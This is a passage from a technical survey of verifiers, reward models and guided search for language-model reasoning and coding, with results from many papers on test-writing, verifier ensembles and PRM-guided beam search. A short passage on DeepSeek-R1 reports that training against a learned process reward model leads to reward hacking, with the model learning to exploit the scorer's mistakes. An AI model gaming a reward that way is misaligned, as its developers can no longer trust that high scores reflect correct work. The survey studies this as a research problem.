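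However, some stronger tests reject correct code. Wu and colleagues report that the SWE-ABS researchers first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests required details specific to one solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some have tests that require unstated details. Others have tests that accept incomplete fixes, which engineers judged to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

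Most new programming tasks come without tests, so the model often has to write them. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models used model-written tests to help repair code for 449 software issues. Among the initial patches that passed these tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o failed the hidden tests. The models then revised their patches using the test results. The number of patches that passed the model-written tests rose by 22 for each model, but the number of those that failed the hidden tests rose by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. Revision therefore produced more correct patches, but most of the additional passing patches were wrong, as one would expect if the remaining issues were harder.

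Newer models still write verifiers that reject too many valid solutions. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 models write verifiers for 222 agent tasks, including code changes, and tested them on solutions already known to be valid or invalid. Verifiers from the best model, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. With a = 0.054 and b = 0.326, a pass multiplies the odds of correctness by about 12, but a solution that passes on the hard problem is correct only 11% of the time. In the records that the researchers analysed, around 90% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to a task, so resampling against them would never produce a pass.

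A simple safeguard is to discard any set of tests that rejects a program known to be correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tried this with tests that models had written without step-by-step reasoning. False rejections fell from between 58% and 92% to at most 5%, but only 5% to 39% of the test sets survived. The models had mostly chosen good inputs but miscalculated the expected outputs. Taking those outputs from a correct program instead made 3 to 11 times as many test sets usable. This helps with building benchmarks and training data, but someone who needs a new program does not yet have a correct one to compare against.

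Current agents can write very good tests when they have a correct program and can run code. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave five agents the problem statement and one correct solution for each of 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. Each agent's tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2% of known faulty programs, compared with 93.6% for the official tests. Together, the agents also exposed bugs in 906 of 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted.

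*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports a similar benefit from adding generated tests to the original ones, which cut the average false-positive rate on 300 problems from 8.3% to 2.1%. For the hard problem above, this would raise the chance that a passing program is correct from 11% to 32%, if b stayed at zero. But some of the added tests also rejected correct programs.

A model that misunderstands the task may write both a wrong program and tests that miss the mistake. In *Verification Trap* (2026), models received a prompt with the false statement that the input list was already sorted. They then wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, the tests most likely to expose a program that relied on that statement.

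### Combining weak verifiers

A few independent checks can eliminate most false positives. If three verifiers each independently accept 5% of wrong programs, only 0.0125% of wrong programs pass all three. Even if each verifier rejects 10% of correct programs, a program for the hard problem that passes all three is correct about 98% of the time. However, if the verifiers all make the same errors, as reward models in an ensemble can, 5% of wrong programs still pass.

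Weaver, a method first released in 2025, combines many weak verifiers and gives the more accurate ones more weight. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, tested it with 33 reward models and language-model judges. Weaver turns their scores into yes/no votes, drops the least useful verifiers and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. For example, if half the answers are correct and two equally accurate verifiers make independent mistakes, they agree on 82% of answers when each is right 90% of the time, but on only 52% when each is right 60% of the time. Weaver needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how many answers are correct overall.

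It then combines the votes using Bayes' rule. A "yes" from a verifier that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of correctness by 9, while a "no" from one that is right 60% of the time divides them by 1.5. The accurate verifier therefore narrowly outweighs five of the weaker ones.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen answers:

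| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver closed almost four-fifths of the gap between choosing the most common answer and using a perfect verifier. An unweighted average of the verifiers' scores did worse than choosing the most common answer, so the weights matter. Running dozens of large verifiers takes a lot of computation, but a 400-million-parameter model trained on Weaver's combined scores kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computation for verification.

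None of the four question sets involved writing code, so the size of the gain on code is unknown. Weaver performed poorly on a set of very hard mathematics problems because so few of the 100 answers were correct. Its estimates assume that verifiers make independent mistakes, but many shared the same biases on hard questions, so each additional verifier helped less.

Iyengar found strong evidence of shared mistakes on MATH-500, where a third of wrong answers passed at least six of eight language-model judges. When judges share mistakes, a majority vote can make a pass less trustworthy. Suppose half the answers are correct, and each judge accepts a correct answer 95% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 30% are convincing, and each judge accepts these 70% of the time and always rejects the rest. With one judge, 82% of accepted answers are correct. With a majority vote of many judges, nearly all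 the correct answers pass, but so do nearly all the convincing wrong ones, and only 77% of accepted answers are correct.

Iyengar therefore recommends measuring the verifiers' errors on a small labelled sample before deciding how to divide a budget between more answers and more checks. Across several mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

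## Step-by-step search in mathematics

A model writes a mathematical solution in steps, and a *process reward model* (PRM) can score the unfinished solution after each step. The PRM is a learned proxy that takes the problem and the solution so far as input. Beam search uses its scores to select which solutions to continue.

Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are not multiples of 3. The model proposes three first steps, and the search has room for two:

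| First step | Correct? | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| There are 34 multiples of 3 up to 100. | No, there are 33 | 0.85 |
| The numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. | Yes | 0.80 |
| Pair the numbers as 1 + 2, 4 + 5, and so on up to 97 + 98, then add 100. | Yes | 0.60 |

The search drops the third path. The first already contains an error, so if the model later makes a mistake in the second, the search will probably miss the right answer, 3,367. Beam search risks losing a path to the right answer at every step. Best-of-N would have finished all three solutions before scoring them, so a second check could still have found a right one.

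### Guidance helps small searches and hurts large ones

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with *repeated sampling*, which generates complete solutions without guidance. The experiments used the base models Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty.

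They tested two kinds of scorer. The first learned from whether whole solutions reached the right answer. It estimates the *value function*, the expected true reward of the finished answer given the part written so far. Here, that is the chance of getting the problem right. The second learned from labels on individual steps and predicts whether the latest step is correct. A correct but useless step should therefore get a high score from the step-trained scorer and a lower one from the outcome-trained scorer.

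Yu and colleagues measured the *solve-at-least-once rate*, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. On GSM8K, search with the step-trained scorer led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method returned one solution. Search was behind when each returned 16 solutions, and it trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the outcome-trained scorer at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

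The next table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. The researchers left the level in each "unfamiliar" row out of the training data.

| MATH problems | Outcome-trained, 1 solution | Outcome-trained, 32 solutions | Step-trained, 1 solution | Step-trained, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
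| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guidance did the most damage on hard problems, where efficient search would be most useful. At 32 solutions, unfamiliarity added 6.5 and 8.9 points to the outcome-trained scorer's losses, but only 2.3 and 1.3 points to the step-trained scorer's losses, which were already very large. Yu and colleagues suspect that the step-trained scorer did worse partly because its public training data, Math-Shepherd, is noisy and lacks labels for some steps.

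The comparison matches the number of finished solutions, not the amount of computation. Guided search wrote eight possible next steps for every path it kept, so it generated more text and still lost at 32 solutions.

The solve-at-least-once rate favours unguided sampling in another way, because it rewards variety. If each of 32 independent solutions has a 5% chance of being right, at least one is right 81% of the time. Now suppose a guided search returns 32 solutions that share an opening, and they are all right 30% of the time and all wrong otherwise. The average solution is six times as likely to be right, but the solve-at-least-once rate is only 30%.

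Which measure matters depends on how the solutions are used. Yu and colleagues point out that the solve-at-least-once rate is an upper limit on the accuracy of a single answer chosen from the set. The two are equal only if a correct solution is chosen whenever the set contains one, as can happen when a computer checks formal proofs.

### Where the search loses the right path

A search can fail because the model never produced a good partial solution, or because the search discarded one. To tell these cases apart, Yu and colleagues had the model complete each partial solution four times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. They called a partial solution valid if any completion reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to generation if the model produced no valid partial solution at some step, and to selection if it produced at least one but the search kept none.

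Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of failures across six settings, all of which used the outcome-trained scorer and a search that kept eight of 64 candidates. The validity test is imperfect because a path from which the model succeeds 1% of the time would pass in only about 15% of cases, even with 16 attempts.

Generating more candidates did not solve the problem. In one test of the first selection alone, the researchers increased the number of candidates to as many as 256. More problems then had a valid path among the candidates, but the share of problems for which the scorers kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Selection failed most often when few candidates were valid.

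Yu and colleagues then made the selection partly random, using the same weights as soft best-of-N, e^(λ × score). At λ = 0.1, a candidate with a score of 1 is only 1.11 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0. Selecting almost at random in this way kept at least one valid path more often than taking the scorer's top eight, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on both unfamiliar levels. Some of the difference may come from variety, since eight high-scoring candidates can be nearly identical.

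Random selection ignores useful scores along with misleading ones. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, tried to add randomness only where the scorer is unsure. Their scorer produces a range of plausible values for each path, and the range should be wider for paths unlike those in its training data. The search draws one value from each range, keeps the path with the highest draw, and repeats this until it has enough different paths. An uncertain path with a mediocre average score therefore sometimes survives. The table shows solve-at-least-once rates for Mistral 7B on GSM8K:

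| Finished solutions | Repeated sampling | Ordinary guided search | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

The new method removed most of the loss at 16 solutions but only matched repeated sampling. At one solution, it lost a third of the benefit of guidance.

The table also allows a fairer comparison of the methods at similar amounts of computation. A guided search that returns one solution writes eight candidates per step, so it generates very roughly as much text as eight unguided solutions. If a perfect checker picks among the eight unguided solutions, they score higher, at 84.7% against 75.4% for the guided search. Without a perfect checker, some other method is needed to choose among the eight.

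### Accuracy when the system must give one answer

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured the accuracy of a single final answer, a measure that doesn't favor repeated sampling for its variety. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a PRM from the same family on 23 sets of problems. In best-of-8, the PRM chose among eight finished solutions.

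Their other methods included greedy search, which keeps only one path, and Monte Carlo tree search, which completes solutions from different branches and uses their final scores to decide where to search next. Best-first search extends the highest-scoring unfinished path anywhere in the tree.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 million |
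| Most common of eight answers | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Beam search, 4 paths, cumulative scores | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |

No tree search was significantly better than best-of-8. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly worse, but they generated about 2.5 and 11 times as many tokens, respectively. Only greedy search with six candidates generated less text than best-of-8, by a third, and it was 1.1 points less accurate. Best-first search did badly partly because it reached a final answer on only about half the problems.

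One outlier also lowers the average for Monte Carlo tree search. On MMLU-STEM, a set of questions from multiple subjects, tree search scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Over the other 22 sets, tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%.

At least one of the eight unguided solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the PRM also missed many correct answers when it judged finished work. Its scores were less informative earlier in a solution, with a correlation with whether the final answer was right of about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. Cinquin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the PRM becomes unreliable, but part of the drop would occur even with a perfect value function, because the outcome is still undecided early in a solution. Either way, a search that prunes early relies on less informative scores.

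### The chance of losing every viable path

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, calculated how often such errors should derail a search. They call a partial solution *viable* if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. Their model of the scorer is

score = value + bias + noise

The value is the score that a perfect scorer would give. The bias is a fixed error for each partial solution and cannot exceed a certain size. The noise is normally distributed, independent for each candidate, and has the same variance for all candidates at the same step.

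Consider a greedy search with V viable and W non-viable candidates. Let g be the largest gap between a viable and a non-viable candidate in value plus bias, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Then, for any number a,

chance of picking a non-viable path ≥ Φ(a)^V × [1 − Φ(a + g)^W]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. To prove this, Joo and Klabjan set a cutoff a standard deviations above the best viable candidate's value plus bias. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate has enough noise to pass the cutoff. The second is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate does pass it. If both happen, the highest score belongs to a non-viable path. Since the bound holds for every a, we can use whichever value makes it strongest.

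With one viable candidate, 15 non-viable ones and a gap of two standard deviations, the best choice of a is about −0.5. The viable candidate's noise is below −0.5 with probability 0.31. Each non-viable candidate needs noise above 1.5 to pass the cutoff, which happens with probability 0.067, so at least one of the 15 passes with probability 0.65. Both happen with probability 0.20, so the search survives the step with probability at most 0.80. If every step is like this one, it survives ten steps with probability at most 0.80^10, or about 0.11.

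Beam search is safer because a single overrated path cannot push out all the others. A search that keeps w paths loses every viable one only if at least w non-viable candidates pass the cutoff, so a binomial probability replaces the second factor. The table compares the bounds with the exact probabilities for the same example, in which every non-viable candidate trails by exactly two standard deviations.

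| Paths kept | Chance of failure per step, bound | Chance of failure per step, exact | Survival over ten steps, bound | Survival over ten steps, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 0.20 | 0.40 | at most 0.11 | 0.006 |
| 4 | at least 0.05 | 0.11 | at most 0.60 | 0.30 |

Greedy search fails often in this example because only one candidate in 16 is viable. If eight were viable, it would fail at about 1% of steps and complete ten steps without failing 89% of the time. A PRM is therefore least able to keep a search on track when the base model is weak and few candidates are viable, which agrees with where Yu and colleagues found most failed selections.

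Bias harms the search by shrinking the gap, g. If the scorer overrates the 15 non-viable paths by enough to cancel the viable path's advantage, g is zero and the search picks the viable path one time in 16, the same as choosing at random. Any further bias towards the non-viable paths makes guidance worse than random.

Joo and Klabjan warn that generating more candidates may not help, because noise can then lift more non-viable paths above viable ones. But a larger pool can also contain more viable paths. If the number of candidates in the example rises from 16 to 64 and one in 16 is still viable, the exact chance that greedy search fails falls from 0.40 to 0.20. Independent noise of equal size cannot by itself explain why larger pools sometimes hurt in Yu and colleagues' experiments. More likely causes are errors that are larger for wrong paths or shared by many similar wrong paths.

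The abstract also states that wrong paths become more likely to get falsely high scores as the reasoning gets deeper, but the theorems support a weaker claim. They assume that neither the limit on bias nor the noise grows from step to step, so the risk accumulates because the search must keep a viable path at every selection. The multiplication also assumes that a non-viable path can't become viable again, which is too pessimistic for models that go back and correct mistakes.

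### A limit on the number of candidates

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, used similar reasoning to propose a maximum useful number of candidates per step:

n = 1 + exp(gap² / (2 × noise variance))

The formula assumes that one candidate is correct and that the rest share the same lower value. The limit is the number of candidates at which the best wrong candidate's expected score equals the correct one's. The maximum of n normal errors grows approximately as √(2 log n), so a gap of two standard deviations gives a limit of about eight candidates.

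This limit is too strict as a test of whether guidance is worth having. The example with 16 candidates exceeds it, yet the correct candidate still gets the highest score 60% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is conservative, because beam search keeps several paths and several correct paths may exist.

Their experiments are more encouraging for PRMs. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions in ten subjects. The search kept up to four paths and generated the same number of continuations for each. One version used a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd. The other used *perplexity*, a measure of how predictable the text is under the model's own probabilities, and preferred the more predictable paths.

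| Model | Perplexity, 1 path → 4 paths | PRM, 1 path → 4 paths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

Dalal and colleagues blame perplexity's failure on noise. Misspecification seems at least as likely a cause, because fluent and predictable text can still be wrong. The gains with the PRM are consistent with the losses that Yu and colleagues found, because the baseline here was a single unguided solution, which guidance also beat in the earlier experiments. Dalal and colleagues could test no more than four paths, so they did not find where the PRM's benefit ends.

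They recommend a small trial before widening a search. If keeping two paths does no better than a single sample on problems with known answers, the scorer is probably not accurate enough for a wider search. Very close scores are another warning sign. In biology questions with Mistral, the top two perplexity scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of selections.

### Maximin search

Joo and Klabjan propose a different way to choose which paths survive. Ordinary beam search keeps the paths with the highest scores, even if they are almost identical. *Maximin search* chooses the set of paths that maximises

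total score − B × √(total similarity)

The total similarity is the sum of every path's similarity to itself and to each other path in the set. A path has a similarity of 1 to itself and between 0 and 1 to any other, depending on how alike the PRM's internal representations of the two are. Each pair counts in both orders, so two identical paths have a total similarity of 4 and two unrelated paths have 2.

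Suppose the search can keep two of three paths, which score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The first two are near copies and the third is unrelated. With B = 0.2, the two near copies get 1.78 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.38, while the first and third paths get 1.70 − 0.2 × 1.41 = 1.42, so maximin search keeps the first and third. With B = 0.1, it would keep the near copies.

The penalty comes from Joo and Klabjan's assumption that the PRM makes similar errors on similar paths, and that B limits the overall size of the error function. If a PRM overrates one kind of argument, every path that uses that kind of argument gets an inflated score, and a search that keeps only those paths could be entirely mistaken. The penalty equals the largest total error that a set of paths could have under this assumption, so the method maximises the minimum total value that the set could have, hence its name.

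These errors differ from the independent noise in the theorems about failure. If all errors were independent, knowing that two paths are similar would not help predict their errors. Maximin search addresses shared bias, including truncation bias and misspecification, as long as the bias differs between kinds of path. Its drawback is that it may reject a good path for resembling another good one. When the search keeps only one path, the penalty is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which path is chosen.

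Finding the best set exactly would be slow, since there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 paths from 64. The algorithm instead builds a set one path at a time, then swaps paths in and out as long as this improves the objective. It added about 0.3% to the running time in the smaller searches.

Setting B properly would require the true values of some unfinished solutions. Joo and Klabjan instead estimate B from how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution, a heuristic that their theorems do not justify. On 100 MATH problems, this heuristic gave an accuracy of 79%, while fixing B at 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 gave 71%, 78%, 77% and 74% respectively. Each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points.

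### Results by benchmark

Joo and Klabjan tested maximin search with two small base models and a Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. With a budget of 16, best-of-N writes 16 complete solutions, while the two guided searches keep four paths and write four continuations of each. Every figure is the accuracy of one final answer.

| Base model and test | Best-of-16 | PRM beam search, 16 | Maximin, 16 | Best-of-64 | PRM beam search, 64 | Maximin, 64 |
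|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 87.3% | 87.4% | 88.9% | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 8.9% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 15.6% | 13.3% | 15.6% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.3% | 88.9% | 89.8% | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
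| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 4.4% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2025 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 7.8% |

Ordinary PRM beam search won five of the 16 comparisons with best-of-N, tied two and lost nine. But with Phi and a budget of 64, it won on all four tests, so a larger search did not always make guidance less useful.

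Maximin search beat ordinary PRM search in 13 of 16 comparisons, and its average advantage over all 16 was about two percentage points. Among all the methods in the paper, including three not shown here, it had the best result in ten settings and tied for the best in four. With Qwen on the AIME contests, it only matched best-of-N. Maximin search also lost less accuracy than ordinary PRM search when the researchers added noise to the scores.

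The paper's main claim is an average improvement of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM search. These are relative gains, and they depend heavily on AIME, a contest with 30 problems a year. On AIME 2024 with Phi and a budget of 16, maximin search succeeded in 8 of 90 attempts over three runs and ordinary search in 4, which counts as a gain of about 100%. Simple averages of the relative gains in the published table do not reproduce the 17% to 35% range. They are 28% and 3% for Qwen with budgets of 16 and 64, and 26% and 9% for Phi.

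Some of the AIME figures in the paper's text also disagree with its table. With a budget of 64, maximin search raised Phi's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 6.7% to 13.3% according to the text, but from 7.8% to 8.9% according to the table. For Qwen with a budget of 16, ordinary PRM search scored 10.0% in the text and 8.9% in the table. The results on GSM8K and MATH-500 are firmer evidence because those tests are much larger. On MATH-500, maximin search beat ordinary PRM search by 0.6 to 4.4 points.

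### PRMs in large reasoning systems

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried PRMs and Monte Carlo tree search early in developing its reasoning model R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists both among its unsuccessful attempts. The company concluded that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the PRM takes extra resources and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists two further objections, that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. For the first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek used fixed rules that checked the final answer and its format.

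DeepSeek's objections are mainly about training, where a model can learn over many updates to exploit the PRM. A search that uses a PRM only to choose among a fixed model's solutions exploits the PRM's mistakes less. DeepSeek wrote that Monte Carlo tree search can improve answers when paired with a value model trained in advance, but that it could not use the search to keep improving the model. DeepSeek's report dates from January 2025, so it may not reflect how the leading developers build reasoning systems now.

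Researchers are still improving PRMs, and the choice of scorer makes a large difference. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) presents a new way of training a PRM that raised beam search accuracy by 4.9% over an outcome-trained scorer on both MATH-500 and Gaokao, a set of Chinese exam problems. That result used the larger of two PRMs and 12 continuations per path. It compares scorers within the same beam search, so it does not show whether the best one also beats unguided sampling with the same compute.

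Newer PRMs still have trouble with unfamiliar reasoning. In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) paired two PRMs with two base models. One of the PRMs was the Qwen model that Cinquin and colleagues used. They estimated each PRM's uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the score changed. The scores varied more, and the search was less accurate, when the base model's solutions differed from the PRM's training data. In one search with the older Math-Shepherd PRM, a step with a calculation error scored 0.85 and a correct one scored 0.76. The wrong step's score had a variance of 0.032, compared with 0.001 for the correct step.

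Their search uses this information to rescore promising but uncertain paths before pruning them, and it was more accurate than other guided methods on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. They also prove that, in a simplified model, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of steps when a search ignores uncertainty, but only slightly faster than the square root of that number when it averages more and more score samples. The second result assumes that the scores are right on average, so it covers noise but not a bias that every sample shares.

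*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses a PRM that reports how reliable each score is along with the score itself. The search uses both numbers to decide when to stop and which uncertain path to continue. An uncertain score can be a reason to keep an unfinished path, because later steps may still show that it is good. Pessimism in best-of-N instead counts uncertainty against an answer, because the system is about to return it.

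## Scoring unfinished answers

A process reward model (PRM) learns from partial solutions, so developers must label individual steps or generate many completions to train one. Some methods for guiding chatbots avoid this work by using an ordinary reward model, trained only on whole answers, to score the unfinished answer after every token. These scores contain truncation bias, and nothing in the training limits its size.

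### What training on whole answers leaves open

Reward models usually learn from pairs of finished answers. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the chance that people prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the first answer's score minus the second's. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded preferences. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained this way can give unfinished answers arbitrary scores.

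The reason is that only the scores of finished answers affect the training loss. Suppose an answer has two steps, an opening (A or B) and an ending (1 or 2). Here are three possible scorers:

| Text | Scorer X | Scorer Y | Scorer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ending 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A, ending 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, ending 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, ending 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A alone | 2 | 0 | −5 |
| B alone | −0.5 | 0 | 5 |

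Scorers X, Y and Z all predict the same preferences between finished answers, such as an 88% chance that people prefer A1 to A2. They therefore fit the training data equally well, and best-of-N gives the same results with each. But a search that picks the opening first chooses A with X, gets no guidance from Y, and chooses B with Z. The best available answer that starts with B scores 0.

The theorem describes what training permits, but real reward models use the same parameters for short and long texts, and half an answer often resembles a short complete one, so their partial scores may still be useful. When Rashid and colleagues used a whole-answer reward model to guide summarization, the average reward rose from −0.11 to 1.57, and it reached 2.36 with a reward model trained on unfinished answers. In English-to-German translation, the whole-answer model lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap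 with a reference translation, from 31.7 without guidance to 29.4, while the model trained on unfinished answers raised it to 33.2. Each BLEU score has an uncertainty of about 3.5, so the translation results are only suggestive.

### Three meanings of a good partial score

Developers who train a scorer on unfinished answers have to decide what the scores should mean. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared three possibilities in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*.

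The simplest way to score an unfinished answer is to copy the label of the whole answer, as in the 2024 experiments. If people preferred one answer to another, the developers cut both off after the same number of tokens and treat the preferred answer's fragment as the better one. The scores then depend on which comparisons are in the data. Suppose the best answer begins with A and beats an answer that begins with B, which beats two weak answers that begin with A. A has lost two of its three comparisons, so the scorer ranks B higher, even though only A leads to the best answer.

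An unfinished answer can also be scored by its value function, the average reward of the continuations that the base model would write. To train a scorer to estimate this average, developers let the base model complete many fragments, score the results with a reward model, and train the scorer to predict those scores by minimizing squared error. Suppose that after fragment A the base model writes an answer worth 6 half the time and one worth −6 otherwise, while after fragment B it always writes one worth 4. A then scores 0 and B scores 4.

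The score could also be the reward of the best possible continuation, which is 6 for A and 4 for B. Nobody can check every continuation, but the score of a fragment should equal the highest score among the fragments one token longer. Training therefore alternates between ordinary comparisons of whole answers and a penalty of

½ × (score of the fragment − highest score one token later)²

The network scores every possible next token at once, so it can find the highest in a single pass.

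Rashid and colleagues prefer to score a fragment by its best continuation because the other two meanings can rank the opening of the best answer too low. They also argue that a score should not depend on the base model it is supposed to improve. But the better opening depends on what the search does next. If the base model finishes the answer without guidance, B is better by 4 points. If the system can write n endings and reliably keep the best, A is worth 6 × (1 − 2^(1−n)) on average, which is 3 with two endings and 4.5 with three. A is therefore better only with three or more endings. Taking the maximum over a whole vocabulary is also subject to the optimizer's curse, and training passes the error back to earlier fragments.

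The 2025 experiments guided a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote summaries and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that answered users. A separate reward model rated the results:

| Guidance | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Whole-answer reward model | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Label of the whole | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| Average continuation | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| Best continuation | 2.05 | 1.80 |

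The standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.19, so the best-continuation scorer's lead over the scorer that uses the whole answer's label is fairly clear for summaries but not for dialogue. The best-continuation scorer was also about six times faster, because the others had to rate each candidate token separately.

Scoring only finished answers can work better still. In the 2024 dialogue test, best-of-10 reached an average reward of 0.17, compared with −0.88 for guidance by a scorer trained on fragments. However, best-of-10 had to generate ten full answers for each prompt. On summaries, the two methods performed about equally well.

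### How well early scores predict later ones

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, tested how well whole-answer reward models score fragments. They took pairs of chatbot answers with known human preferences, cut both answers off at the same point and compared the scores. The fragment of the preferred answer scored higher 57% of the time after five tokens and 60% after 50 tokens. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some of these errors are unavoidable so early in an answer.

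The researchers want scorers to have *score consistency*, which means that if one whole answer scores at least as high as another, each of its beginnings should score at least as high as the other's beginning of the same length. They offer a proof that such a scorer can guide a search to the highest-scoring answer, but the proof overlooks ties that the condition can force. Suppose two answers that begin with A score 10 and 0, and one that begins with B scores 5. Because 10 is more than 5, A must score at least as high as B, and because 5 is more than 0, B must score at least as high as A. A and B therefore tie, and a search that chooses B misses the best answer.

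The SP-PRM training method aims for partial consistency. It cuts pairs of answers off at random points and gives each shortened pair the label of the full pair. It then removes pairs whose labels conflict with a reference reward model's scores, and gives more weight to those on which the reference model is more confident. Agreement with human preferences after 50 tokens rose to about 65%. Training without the reference model led to repetitive text, such as a scrambled egg recipe that ended with "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve."

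The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4 as the grader.

| When the scorer intervenes | Whole-answer reward model | SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| After every token, keeping a single path | 45.5% | 52.5% |
| After every token, with beam search | 54.5% | 57.0% |
| After every chunk of several tokens, with beam search | 57.5% | 61.0% |
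| After the whole answer (best-of-16) | 63.5% | 65.5% |

Token-by-token guidance gave lower accuracy than no guidance when the system kept a single path, though SP-PRM recovered most of the loss. With beam search, token-by-token guidance was barely better than no guidance when the whole-answer model did the scoring, and 3 points better when SP-PRM did. Beam search over longer chunks was more accurate, and best-of-16 was the most accurate. Waiting for finished answers did not always help, since best-of-8 with the whole-answer model reached only 50.5%.

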